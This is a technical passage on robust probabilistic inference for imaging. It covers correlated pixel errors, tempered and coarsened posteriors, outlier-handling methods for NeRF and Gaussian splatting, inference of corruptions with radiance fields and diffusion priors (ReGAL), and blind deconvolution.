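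## Allowing for errors that are correlated across pixels

Every likelihood so far is a product of one term per measurement, which is correct only if the measurement errors are independent. Errors in an image rarely are. A wrong exposure shifts every pixel, and a person walking past the camera corrupts a block of them. Multiplying the terms anyway counts the same error many times, so the stated uncertainty is too small.

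### How many measurements an image is worth

Suppose $n$ pixels of a depth camera all measure the distance to one wall. Each error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent measurements that would give the same precision. For 100 pixels with a correlation of 0.1, it is about 9. If $\sigma$ is 5 cm, the true standard deviation is 1.65 cm, which is 3.3 times the 0.50 cm reported by a program that assumes independence.

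A correlation of 0.1 means that only a tenth of each pixel's error variance comes from a shared cause. Adding pixels averages away the other nine tenths but not the shared part, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/\rho = 10$. With 10,000 pixels, the program reports an uncertainty of 0.05 cm when the true uncertainty is 1.58 cm, so the overconfidence has grown to a factor of 32.

The effect on the odds is more drastic. With 100 pixels, assuming independent errors multiplies the log-odds between two wall distances by 10.9, so evidence that actually favours one distance by 3 to 1 appears to favour it by about 160,000 to 1.

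Real correlations usually fall with distance between pixels, but the formula still holds for a plain average if $\rho$ is the mean correlation over all pairs. For differences within the image, such as the height of a step in the wall, the independent model is slightly underconfident rather than overconfident, because a shared error cancels.

Giving each pixel a heavy-tailed likelihood does not account for errors that are correlated across pixels. If a miscalibration shifts every reading by one noise scale, the Student-t with $\nu=4$ gives each reading a weight of exactly 1, and the stated standard deviation still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Large errors cause a different problem. In the wall program's mixture, each clutter reading lowers the log-likelihood by 6.6, so a person covering 400 pixels lowers it by about 2,600, even though the person is a single event. A scene with a false object in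 the person's place can avoid most of that penalty.

### Modelling the covariance

The direct remedy is a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a vector of residuals $r$,

$$-\log p(x\mid s) = \tfrac12\, r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r + \tfrac12\log|\Sigma| + \text{const}.$$

For an image of a million pixels, $\Sigma$ has $10^{12}$ entries. A low-rank model makes it manageable by writing $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + UU^\top$, where each of the $k$ columns of $U$ is a pattern of shared error, such as a uniform shift or a gradient from left to right. Then

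$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Bigl(I - U\bigl(\sigma^2 I + U^\top U\bigr)^{-1}U^\top\Bigr),$$

and the program only has to invert a $k\times k$ matrix. The uncertainty grows where it should. A uniform shift looks exactly like a wall at a slightly different distance, so it widens the posterior for the distance but hardly affects the posterior for the wall's texture.

This approach works if the designer knows the error patterns or can learn them from images of known scenes. It suits lighting and calibration errors but handles passers-by poorly, because a person can appear anywhere in any shape, and a Gaussian is a poor model of errors that are usually absent but occasionally very large.

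### Using fewer measurements or a weaker likelihood

Using only some of the pixels, spaced widely enough that their errors are nearly independent, takes less computation. If correlation falls as $e^{-\text{distance}/5}$, pixels 15 apart have a correlation of 0.05. This thinning loses fine detail, because a lamp post can fall between the samples. It also helps less when all the pixels share an error. Ten of the 100 wall pixels have an effective sample size of 5.3, so the standard deviation calculated by assuming independence is still too small by a factor of 1.4, and thinning has discarded some real information.

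Another option is to keep every pixel but raise the likelihood to a power $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, which statisticians call tempering:

$$p_\zeta(s\mid x)\;\propto\; p(s)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid s)^{\zeta}.$$

This roughly reduces the effective sample size from $n$ to $n\zeta$. For the 100 pixels, $\zeta = 0.092$ gives the right width.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive such a power from an explicit assumption about corruption. They suppose that ideal data would follow the model exactly and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version. It would then be wrong to condition on the ideal data being equal to the observed data. They condition instead on the two empirical distributions being within a distance $R$ of each other, measured by relative entropy. Since nobody knows $R$, they give it an exponential prior with mean $1/\alpha$. The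 resulting "coarsened" posterior is approximately a power posterior with

$$\zeta_n = \frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}, \qquad n\zeta_n = \frac{1}{1/n+1/\alpha}.$$

However much data arrives, the effective sample size stays below $\alpha$.

In their example, an experimenter tests whether a coin is fair but wants to tolerate errors that shift the share of heads by about two percentage points, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1/(2\times0.02^2) = 1250$. Suppose 100,000 tosses give 51% heads and the prior odds are even. By their formulas, the standard posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million, while the coarsened one is 96%. If 56% of the tosses are heads, which is outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejects the fair coin, giving it a probability of 0.4%.

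Setting $\alpha$ to about $1/\rho$ reproduces the effective sample size formula almost exactly. This helps in choosing $\alpha$ but doesn't prove that the method suits correlated pixels, because the basic derivation assumes independent draws from a slightly wrong distribution. Miller and Dunson treat time series and regression separately. They also note that the method's main drawback is a posterior that is wider than necessary if the corruption is milder than expected.

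A more serious limitation for perception is that tempering does not move the peak under a flat prior, just as a larger $\sigma$ left the wall estimate at 2.602 m. Tempering therefore has to be combined with a robust likelihood. This makes the estimate harder to compute, because raising a mixture to a power breaks the simple algorithms that alternate between the labels and the parameters. A single power also discounts clean and corrupted regions equally.

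### Linking the outlier labels

When the spoilt pixels form a block, the model can say so. Let $o_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ is an outlier and 0 if it is an inlier. In place of a separate outlier probability for each pixel, a random field gives all the labels a joint prior,

$$p(o)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\beta\sum_{i\sim j}\mathbf 1[o_i=o_j]\Bigr),$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and $\beta$ sets how strongly neighbours agree. The log-odds that a pixel is an outlier then rise by $\beta$ for each outlier neighbour and fall by $\beta$ for each inlier neighbour.

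With the wall's noise scale and clutter range, and $\beta = 1.5$, the odds are 80 to 1 that a depth pixel that fits the wall perfectly is an inlier, judged on its own evidence. If all four neighbours are outliers, the odds become 5 to 1 that this pixel is an outlier too, which is reasonable because a patch of the intruder can match the wall by chance. For a pixel that is four noise scales off, the odds are 37 to 1 that it is an outlier on its own evidence, but four inlier neighbours change them to 11 to 1 that it is an inlier.

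The field's penalty for marking an intruder depends on the length of its outline instead of its area. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, marking a 20 × 20 block as outliers lowers the log-probability by 880 if each pixel is labelled separately, but by only 120 under the field. Marking a cable one pixel wide and 400 long lowers it by about 1,200 under the field, which therefore tends to treat thin intruders as part of the scene. The field also doesn't reduce a penalty of 4.4 per pixel that arises because the clutter density treats outlier pixel values as independent. Reducing that penalty requires a model that predicts what the intruder looks like.

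For a fixed scene, graph-cut algorithms find the most probable labelling exactly. Averaging over all $2^n$ labellings takes approximation.

### Photographs with people in the way

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly in three-dimensional reconstruction from photographs. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives the density and colour of every point in a scene, and the colour can depend on the viewing direction. The network is trained to render pixels that match the photographs, usually by minimising squared error. A newer method, 3D Gaussian splatting, replaces the network with a large set of soft coloured ellipsoids ("Gaussian" describes their shape, not the noise). Both methods assume that two photographs taken from the same position would be identical.

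A tourist who appears in a few photographs breaks that assumption, but the model is flexible enough to fit the tourist anyway, by putting coloured fog near the camera or giving the building a colour visible from only one direction. The residual then disappears even though the reconstructed scene is wrong.

Researchers mostly score the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error. An increase of 3 decibels (dB) means the mean squared error is about half as large. PSNR is computed from a single output image, so none of the results below test whether a method's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

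#### A separate component for passers-by

Martin-Brualla, Radwan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF in the Wild*, gave the network a second, "transient" output with its own colour and density for each photograph, plus a noise scale $\beta$ for each pixel (unrelated to the field's $\beta$ above). If $r$ is the colour residual, the loss for one pixel is

$$\frac{\|r\|^2}{2\beta^2} + \log\beta + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \tau_k,$$

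where $\tau_k$ is the transient density at the $k$-th of $K$ points along the line of sight. The last term discourages the model from using the transient component to explain the building. There is no hard outlier label. A pixel's weight is $1/\beta^2$, and the finished picture omits the transient component altogether.

If $\beta$ could vary freely at each pixel, its best value would be $\|r\|$, and the first two terms would reduce to $\tfrac12+\log\|r\|$, a heavy-tailed loss. Pixels are linked because a network renders $\beta$ through the 3D scene from only 16 numbers per photograph. The paper describes the first two terms as a Gaussian negative log-likelihood, but with three colour channels that would require $3\log\beta$. The smaller coefficient lowers the penalty for discounting a pixel.

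"NeRF in the Wild" tested its method on tourist photographs of six landmarks. Plain NeRF averaged 17.2 dB. Adding a vector of 48 numbers per photograph to account for lighting and camera settings raised this to 24.8 dB, and adding the transient component raised it to 25.4 dB. Most of the gain therefore came from modelling an error shared by the whole image. The transient component without the lighting vector gave 14.9 dB, worse than plain NeRF. The paper also excluded photographs in which transient objects filled more than 80% of the frame. The full method's images were still blurry where the camera positions were wrong and in rarely photographed areas such as the ground.

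*DeSplat* (2024) applies this idea to splatting, using separate ellipsoids for the unwanted objects in each view. Adding these ellipsoids alone lowered PSNR from 22.75 to 21.37 dB on one scene and from 24.46 to 22.92 dB on another, probably because they also modelled parts of the real scene. The full method regulates the number of these ellipsoids and penalises their opacity.

#### Trimming by patches

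Sabour, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *RobustNeRF*, first tried robust losses on single pixels. Halfway through training, fine texture that the network has not yet learned produces residuals as large as those of an intruder. An aggressive Geman–McClure loss removed both, and a milder one kept both. Their replacement labels pixels in three steps:

1. Mark a pixel as an inlier if its residual is at or below the median.
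2. Also accept a pixel if at least half of the 3 × 3 square around it consists of inliers.
3. Keep or discard each 8 × 8 patch as a whole, depending on whether at least 60% of the 16 × 16 area around it consists of inliers.

The table shows the effect of each step on one scene, a toy crab among objects that change between photographs.

| Training method | PSNR (dB) | Updates needed to reach 30 dB |
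|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 22.97 | never reached |
| Step 1 only | 18.21 | never reached |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 30.01 | 250,000 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 30.75 | 70,000 |
| Squared error, photographs without intruders | 32.55 | 25,000 |

Trimming pixels individually removed the unwanted objects but also the texture, and did worse than using no robust method. Linking each pixel to its immediate neighbours gained almost 12 dB. This result comes from only one scene, but it is the clearest evidence here that linking neighbouring pixels matters more than the shape of the likelihood's tail.

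When the team raised the share of photographs containing intruders on another scene, ordinary training fell from 33 to 25 dB, while RobustNeRF stayed above 31 dB. On clean photographs, RobustNeRF did slightly worse than ordinary training and took longer, because the median rule discards pixels whether or not anything is wrong. It can also miss very small intruders. Reflections are a harder problem, because a highlight that moves with the camera and a person who appears in one photograph can both look like a colour that depends on direction.

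#### Masks from learned features

An intruder whose colour matches the background leaves small residuals, so a rule based on colour keeps part of it. *SpotLessSplats* (Sabour, Goli et al., 2024) groups pixels by features from Stable Diffusion, an image-generating network whose internal features tend to be similar across one object. One version divides each photograph into 100 connected regions and discards a region unless more than half of its pixels pass a residual test. The other trains a small classifier on the features during reconstruction, using pixels with small residuals as examples of the static scene and those with the largest residuals as examples of intruders. The classifier then uses features to label the pixels in between.

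In both versions, the residuals are essentially random at first, so the program phases the masks in gradually. It also sets the residual thresholds from many photographs together, because discarding a fixed share of each photograph would remove too much from a picture of an empty street and too little from a picture of a crowd.

The table gives PSNR in dB on three scenes from NeRF On-the-go, a collection of casual recordings published with a method of the same name.

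| Method | Mountain (few intruders) | Patio (more) | Patio-High (most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNeRF | 18.07 | 17.55 | 12.99 |
| NeRF On-the-go | 20.15 | 20.78 | 21.41 |
| Plain splatting | 20.18 | 18.25 | 18.14 |
| SpotLessSplats, classifier version | 22.53 | 22.24 | 22.84 |

The first two methods use a NeRF, so plain splatting is the fairest comparison. The gain over plain splatting rises from 2.4 to 4.7 dB as the number of intruders increases.

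Sabour and colleagues show that NeRF On-the-go can mask too much. It removed a garden hose from one scene and smoothed the texture out of a carpet in another. The features used in their own method are too coarse for thin structures such as a balloon string, and can also fail to distinguish an intruder from a nearby static object of the same kind.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*DualSplat* (2026) states explicitly that good masks and a good reconstruction depend on each other. Much recent work tries to stop early mistakes from becoming permanent. Splatting adds ellipsoids where the fit is poor, which can help it reproduce transient objects, so *RobustSplat++* (2025) delays adding them until the static structure has formed.

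*Robust Neural Rendering in the Wild with Asymmetric Dual 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) trains two models with different masks and penalises disagreement between them, because artefacts caused by one mask's mistakes are unlikely to appear in both models. A version that needs less compute replaces the second model with a running average of the first. This version averaged 23.40 dB on NeRF On-the-go and 30.27 dB on the RobustNeRF scenes, compared with 22.97 and 29.62 dB for a single model that alternated between the same masks. These gains are small compared with those from linking pixels at all.

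*PDF-GS* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relies on the tendency of splatting to blur or drop content that is inconsistent across views. After each round of training, the method compares the features of every photograph with those of its rendering, masks the places where the difference exceeds a threshold, and starts again from fresh ellipsoids. After three such rounds, a final one restores the detail. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on several datasets. But it counts view-dependent content as a distractor, so the method can mask strong reflections, which is acceptable for a clean model of a courtyard but makes it a poor choice for a shop window.

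Features also fail when the distractor and the scene contain the same kind of thing, such as a person beside a lifelike statue or a moving car among parked ones. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rectifying Mask via Entropy for Distractor-Free 3DGS in Ambiguous Scenarios*, collected 18 such scenes. Their method segments each photograph into objects and measures how uncertain a classifier is about the identity of the rendered pixels. It averages this uncertainty over each object and discards objects above a threshold that adapts during training. A second rule, applied to single pixels, catches pieces the segmentation missed. On the six scenes in their main comparison, the method averages 21.8 dB, against 20.3 dB for both the dual-model method and RobustSplat, the predecessor of RobustSplat++. The same team designed the scenes and the method, so the lead needs independent confirmation. *WilLaGS*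 (2026) points out that methods that depend on pretrained segmentation can also inherit biases from the segmentation model's training data.

All these rules need enough photographs to establish what the static scene looks like. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse View Distractor-Free Gaussian Splatting* that colour residuals become unreliable when there are few photographs, and they add prior knowledge from a pretrained geometry network.

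*Per-View Gaussian Predictions Enable Training-Free Distractor Filtering in Feed-Forward 3DGS* (Seo and Heo, 2026) offers a more direct safeguard for networks that predict the ellipsoids in a single pass. The program leaves out the ellipsoids that came from one photograph and renders that view from the remaining ones. Regions where the rendering's features disagree with the photograph's become candidates for removal, but the program removes a candidate only if doing so reduces the error in the other views. The paper reports consistent gains with three reconstruction networks on two benchmarks. The removal check should protect a hose or a railing that several photographs show, because deleting it would make those views worse. For an object that only one photograph could have shown, the other photographs provide no evidence.

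## Modelling an unknown corruption as part of the scene

With only one photograph, there is no other view to show what lies behind a raindrop, or whether a grey patch is part of a car or fog, so a method has to rely on prior knowledge of what scenes look like. *Robust Inverse Graphics via Probabilistic Inference* (Le, Sountsov and colleagues, 2024) uses such knowledge to recover a clean 3D scene from one corrupted image. It treats the corruption as another unknown to infer and keeps an ordinary Gaussian noise model.

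### Two radiance fields

The scene $s$ is a neural radiance field with a strong prior, learned from clean images. The corruption $c$ is a second radiance field that shares the same space. If the scene has density $\tau_s$ and colour $\gamma_s$ at some point, and the corruption has $\tau_c$ and $\gamma_c$, the combined field has

$$\tau = \tau_s + \tau_c, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\gamma_s\tau_s + \gamma_c\tau_c}{\tau_s+\tau_c}.$$

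The forward model renders this combination as an image $R(s,c)$. The likelihood compares the rendering with the observed image $x$, using the same noise scale for every pixel and colour channel, and the posterior covers both unknowns:

$$p(s,c\mid x)\;\propto\;p(s)\,p(c)\prod_i \mathcal N\bigl(x_i;\,R_i(s,c),\,\sigma^2\bigr), \qquad p(c)\propto 1.$$

With a fixed scene and no $c$, this Gaussian would be as fragile as the one in the wall example. Including the corruption variable makes it robust because $c$ can represent the rain, so no large residual remains. This also accounts for the correlated errors of the previous section, since a cloud covering 400 pixels is one object in $c$ instead of 400 separate outliers.

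The flat prior $p(c)\propto1$ treats every setting of the second network's weights as equally plausible, so the designer doesn't have to list rain, snow or "floaters" (stray blobs of density) in advance. But the designer still has to decide what kind of corruption to model. A radiance field can represent extra matter in front of the camera but not a wrong camera setting, so for images with an unknown field of view, Le and colleagues replace the second field with a single unknown angle.

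A flat prior over weights also does not make all corruptions equally probable. Some appearances correspond to a much larger range of weights than others, so the network's architecture determines which corruptions have higher prior probability.

### The billboard problem

The obvious algorithm would search for the joint MAP estimate of the scene and the corruption. Le and colleagues prove that this fails whenever the corruption is flexible enough. The argument has four steps:

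1. The Gaussian likelihood has a maximum value $L^*$, which it reaches only when the rendering equals the observed image exactly.
2. For any scene at all, some corruption achieves this. It can be an opaque surface just in front of the camera, coloured to match the image.
3. The flat prior assigns that corruption the same density as any other, so the highest joint density available to scene $s$ is $p(s)\,L^*$.
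4. Since $L^*$ is the same for every scene, the best choice is the scene with the highest prior density.

The observed image has dropped out of the choice of scene. The corruption becomes a "billboard" that reproduces the photograph, and behind it stands the most typical car in the training data. (Parts of that car may remain visible where they happen to match the image.)

Neither a smaller noise scale nor a heavy-tailed likelihood helps, because the billboard fits perfectly at any $\sigma$ and leaves no residual to discount. A gradient search may stop before it reaches the full billboard, but it still tends to attribute too much of the image to the corruption.

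### One pixel with something in front of it

The paper's toy example shows what averaging over corruptions changes. The scene is one opaque pixel of brightness $s$. Its prior is a Gaussian centred on 0.2 with variance 0.25, cut off at 0 and 1. A semi-transparent floater hangs in front of it, with brightness $r$ and opacity $\alpha$, both uniform between 0 and 1. The camera measures

$$x = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)s + \text{noise},$$

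where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The reading is 0.5.

The MAP estimate sets $s$ to 0.2, the prior's peak, and the floater makes up the difference. Le and colleagues mark the solution with a completely opaque floater. Any opacity $\alpha$ from 0.375 to 1 gives an equally good solution, also with $s = 0.2$, if the floater's brightness is $r = 0.2 + 0.3/\alpha$.

The full posterior also accounts for how many corruptions fit each scene. If the floater is opaque, its brightness has to be within about 0.1 of the reading. If its opacity is 0.1 and the scene's brightness is 0.5, a floater of any brightness shifts the pixel by at most 0.05, half a noise scale, so every brightness fits. If the scene's brightness is 0.2, none of these faint floaters fit, because they can't raise the pixel to 0.5.

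When the likelihood is averaged numerically over $r$ and $\alpha$, a scene brightness of 0.5 is 2.1 times as likely to produce the reading as a brightness of 0.2. The posterior for $s$ peaks near 0.46, and the posterior probability that the opacity exceeds 0.9 is only about 8%. A single pixel still provides little evidence, and the reading raises the mean of $s$ only from 0.41 to 0.44. But if 100 pixels share one scene brightness, each has its own floater, and all of them read 0.5, the likelihood ratio grows from 2.1 to more than $10^{30}$, while the joint MAP estimate of $s$ remains at 0.2.

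### The variational version

For a real image, the program can't integrate over all the weights of two radiance fields. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(s,c)$ and adjusts it to maximise the evidence lower bound,

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb E_q\bigl[\log p(x,s\mid c) - \log q(s,c)\bigr].$$

The first term rewards scenes and corruptions that are plausible and fit the image. The second rewards a broad $q$ and so penalizes billboards. A billboard has to match the photograph closely, so small changes in its weights spoil the fit and $q$ must be narrow. If a fainter corruption lets one weight vary over a range ten times as wide, the bound rises by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and a network has many weights that could add similar gains.

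Le and colleagues give every component of the scene code and every corruption weight its own independent Gaussian in $q$. They optimise the means and widths by gradient ascent, repeat the process eight times, and keep the run with the highest bound. The independence assumption ignores the fact that a darker scene needs a brighter corruption to produce the same image, so the uncertainty in $q$ is likely to be too small.

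### ReGAL

This version needs a scene prior whose density the program can evaluate. Diffusion models are more expressive priors, but their density is hard to compute. They learn to remove Gaussian noise step by step, so that a program can start from pure noise and end with a new scene. Le and colleagues developed reconstruction guidance with auxiliary latents (ReGAL) to infer a corruption during this process:

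1. Start with a scene code $z$ made of pure noise and an initial corruption $c$.
2. Use the diffusion model's denoiser to predict the clean scene $\hat s(z)$ from the current code.
3. Render $\hat s(z)$ with the current corruption and compare the result with the image. Add the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to $z$ to the denoising direction, and remove a little noise from $z$.
4. Update the corruption by a Langevin step, which follows the gradient and adds random noise:
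$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{\delta}{2}\,\nabla_c\bigl[\log p(c) + \log p(x\mid \hat s(z), c)\bigr] + \sqrt\delta\,\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the code is clean, then decode the scene and update the corruption once more.

The likelihood starts at 1% of its full weight and rises to 100%, because the early predictions of the scene are poor. The noise in step 4 is supposed to produce samples from the corruption's posterior rather than a single optimum. With the settings for rain on single cars ($\delta = 10^{-5}$ and 500 steps), however, that noise alone would move each weight by only about 0.07 in total, so some of the protection against billboards may come from how slowly the corruption changes.

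The procedure is approximate because step 3 treats one predicted scene as the whole range of scenes compatible with the noisy code. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that a well-known sampler using the same approximation is closer to maximising a posterior than to sampling from it. This matters because maximisation produces billboards.

Le and colleagues correct the approximation by running ReGAL $K$ times and weighting each result by the ratio of its density under the model to its density under the sampling procedure. The weighted average converges to the true posterior as $K$ grows. With $K$ at most 8 in the tests, one run usually received almost all the weight, and averaging the runs gave nearly the same output as picking one of them.

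### Results on cars and on mixed scenes

The tests used synthetic images of 128 × 128 pixels. ShapeNet supplied 3,137 cars for training and 349 for evaluation. MultiShapeNet, which places several kinds of object on a textured floor, supplied 10,000 training scenes and 300 for evaluation. The scene priors were trained only on clean images. Some test images were also clean, while others contained simulated rain or cloud or had an unknown field of view between 45° and 135°.

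The baseline was DPT, a neural network that predicts depth from one image. The error in the table is the share of pixels where the object's outline was wrong or the depth was off by more than a set tolerance. The MAP and variational rows use one scene prior, and the ReGAL rows use a diffusion prior.

| Data and method | Clean | Rain | Cloud | Unknown field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeNet cars: DPT | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
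| ShapeNet cars: MAP | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| ShapeNet cars: variational | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| ShapeNet cars: ReGAL, $K=1$ | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| ShapeNet cars: ReGAL, $K=8$ | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MultiShapeNet: DPT | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MultiShapeNet: ReGAL, $K=8$ | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The comparison of MAP with variational inference is the most informative, because both use the same scene prior and the same kind of corruption field. On images of cars, variational inference removed nearly all of the damage done by rain, but it helped much less with cloud, which hides more of the car. ReGAL did better still, but it changed the scene prior as well as the inference method, so its lead over MAP can't be attributed to averaging alone.

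ReGAL's error was slightly lower on images with rain than on clean images, which the paper does not explain. Perhaps the second field also accounts for small mismatches between the learned cars and the real test cars.

Le and colleagues helped DPT considerably by giving it the true outline of each object and choosing the scale and offset that best fitted its depths to the correct ones. Because of this fitting, DPT did not have to distinguish a small near car from a large distant one. The other methods had to find both the outline and the scale. But DPT is a general-purpose network, while the scene prior came from cars of the same collection, in the same pose. DPT also can't separate the depth of the rain from the depth of the car behind it.

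On MultiShapeNet, ReGAL's advantage is one to three percentage points for clean, rainy and cloudy scenes, and nearly nine in ten pixels are still wrong. When the field of view was unknown, ReGAL did worse than DPT. A small error in the inferred angle changes all of ReGAL's depths, whereas DPT's are calibrated against the correct answer, which hides such errors. Le and colleagues attribute the weak results to a scene prior that can't represent the objects in detail. For rain and cloud, they also had to multiply the likelihood by three in the scene update to stop the corruption from explaining too much of the image. They didn't have to do this with the ShapeNet prior.

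On rainy MultiShapeNet scenes, the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the colour reconstructions fell from 19.0 to 15.7 dB as $K$ rose from 1 to 8, although more runs should bring the result closer to the true posterior. Either the weights were too uneven to be useful, or the posterior under this weak prior favours poor scenes, in which case better inference would not help.

### Training on simulated corruptions instead

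The usual alternative is domain randomisation, which adds many simulated corruptions to the training images and teaches a network to give the right answer despite them. Le and colleagues didn't test a network trained this way. They concede that a strong depth network that can give several possible answers could in principle match their method if it were trained on corrupted images. Their results therefore show that inference can cope with corruptions absent from training, but not which approach is more accurate when the corruption is known.

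Work on domain randomisation has continued with better simulators. *Always Clear Depth* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts a diffusion model to turn clear photographs into bad-weather ones and trains a depth network on them. *OpenDepth* (2026) uses a pretrained image editor as the starting point for its depth model. Its tests cover synthetic darkness, snow, motion blur and Gaussian noise, as well as real scenes in difficult conditions.

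Even a familiar corruption can be hard to simulate. Realistic fog depends on the distance at every pixel, so *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) first estimates depth with a separate network. According to the study, errors in these estimates can leave distant regions clear while nearer ones fade into the fog. A depth network trained on such images would learn from those errors.

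Domain randomisation requires drawing examples of the corruption, while inference only requires evaluating how well a proposed corruption explains the image. Le and colleagues can therefore use a flat prior over unbounded weights, even though nobody could draw a sensible training set from it. But inference also requires a 3D prior for the scene, and they acknowledge that such priors cover only a small part of the real world.

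ReGAL is also slow, taking about 7.5 minutes per ShapeNet image and 9.5 minutes per MultiShapeNet image on one A100 graphics processor, for 2,000 steps and eight runs. Cloudy cars needed 5,000 steps, which would take about 19 minutes at the same rate. Le and colleagues suggest training a network to approximate the inference, but that network would need examples of corruptions to train on, which brings back much of the problem that the flat prior avoided. For depth estimation on a moving vehicle, training on simulated corruptions is more practical today, though it may fail on a new corruption.

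### A corruption with only a few unknowns

The billboard proof applies only to a corruption that can reproduce any image. An unknown camera angle or lens can't do that, so a MAP search is safer in those cases. *Infer3D* uses a MAP search in which an image generator produces a view of the object, a fixed network converts it to 3D, and the program adjusts both the generator's input and the camera parameters until the rendering matches the photograph. The search starts from 600 combinations of viewpoint and appearance and gradually discards the worst.

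On indoor scenes photographed through a simulated fisheye lens, the method reached 23.3 dB. CATSplat, a network that reconstructs the scene in a single pass, reached 16.3 dB because it reconstructed the lens distortion as curved walls. Correcting the image with a standard lens model and the true focal lengths raised CATSplat's score to 19.2 dB. On undistorted images, CATSplat did better than the method, with 25.4 dB compared to 24.0 dB.

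In tests on real hydrants and vases, the program also received the true depth map, which a camera alone would not provide. Without the depth map, it scored 17.5 dB on hydrants seen from unfamiliar viewpoints, still above the 15.7 dB of the best single-pass network.

The search takes about 2.8 minutes for an unfamiliar image. To save time, *Infer3D* first checks how well the generator can reproduce the photograph and starts the search only if the error is large. When one image in ten is unfamiliar, the average time per image falls to 19 seconds.

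### Blind inverse problems

Image restoration has a longer history with unknown forward models. In a blind inverse problem, the program has to recover the signal when part of the forward model is unknown. The standard example is a blurred photograph,

$$x = k * s + \text{noise},$$

where the blur kernel $k$ describes how the camera spread each point of the sharp image $s$.

Joint MAP estimation fails here too, but with the roles reversed. The degenerate solution has no blur and a sharp scene identical to the blurred photograph. Common image priors encourage this solution because they favour small differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the penalty is the sum of $|\text{difference}|^{0.8}$. A bright line one pixel wide has a penalty of 2, and blurring it over three pixels lowers this to 0.83. Blurring a single large edge over five pixels instead raises the penalty from 1 to 1.38.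 But photographs contain so much fine texture that the blurred version often has the lower total penalty.

Levin and colleagues analysed this failure in 2009. *Recent Progress in Image Deblurring* (2014) explains that their remedy was to average over all sharp images and estimate only the kernel. The number of unknown pixels grows with the size of the photograph, but the kernel stays small, so a large photograph supplies many measurements for each unknown in the kernel. The program then holds the estimated kernel fixed and restores the image.

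Researchers disagree about why this works in practice. In *Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution*, Wipf and Zhang (2013) point out that practical programs only approximate the average, by treating the pixels as independent. They prove that without noise, the approximate method's objective is equivalent to that of a MAP method, and they attribute the approximate method's success to avoiding bad local optima. They also argue that the best prior is the one that most strongly separates sharp images from blurred ones, even if it describes natural images less well.

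Le and colleagues' variational method makes a similar independence assumption, so part of its advantage over MAP could also come from an easier search. Their experiments can't separate this effect from the benefit of averaging.

Other work complicates the case against MAP. *A Clearer Picture of Blind Deconvolution* (2014) confirms that one popular joint objective doesn't favour the correct image, but finds that a well-known algorithm for it succeeds because its steps don't minimise that objective. *Convergence Analysis of MAP based Blur Kernel Estimation* (2016) shows that even a simple MAP method can reach the right answer under certain conditions.

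#### Diffusion models for the image and the operator

Newer methods use a diffusion model as the image prior. According to *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024), BlindDPS runs two diffusion processes in parallel, one for the image and one for the parameters of the forward model, and links them through the likelihood. GibbsDDRM alternates between updating the image and updating the parameters. It needs only a generic prior for the forward model, so it addressed a setting much like ReGAL's a year earlier, although Le and colleagues believed ReGAL was the first method for diffusion priors that cover only some of the unknowns.

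*Listening to the Noise* (2024) applies the alternating approach to unknown noise parameters. Its algorithm draws a complete clean image given the current noise parameters, draws new parameters given that image, and repeats. ReGAL needs less computation because it updates both the image and the parameters during one pass of denoising, but it has less opportunity to correct an early mistake.

Unlike the method of Le and colleagues, most of these methods rely on a strong prior for the corruption. *Plug-and-Play Posterior Sampling for Blind Inverse Problems* (2025) learned its kernel prior from 100,000 simulated Gaussian and motion blurs, and it restored faces more accurately than BlindDPS and GibbsDDRM. *PRISM* (2025) conditions its kernel prior on the blurred photograph. *Image Deblending with Diffusion Models* (2026) is closer to modelling a scene and its corruption together, because it separates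 two overlaid images and infers how they mix at each point. However, it assumes that both look like natural images.

In blind inverse problems, the type of corruption is usually known but its parameters are not. *Resolving Blind Inverse Problems under Dynamic Range Compression* (2026) considers the harder case in which even the corruption's mathematical form is unknown. A simple model of the corruption is then biased, while an unrestricted network is unstable and can produce gradients that override the image prior. A flat prior over a radiance field carries the same risk, limited only by the requirement that the corruption be matter in 3D space.

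#### Averaging over the operator without inferring it

If the corruption itself is of no interest, the program can average over it directly. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, do this approximately for a forward model $f(s,\psi)$ with uncertain parameters $\psi$. If their covariance is $\Sigma_\psi$ and $J(s)$ records how each parameter changes the predicted data, the likelihood becomes a Gaussian with covariance

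$$\Sigma(s) = \sigma^2 I + J(s)\,\Sigma_\psi\,J(s)^\top.$$

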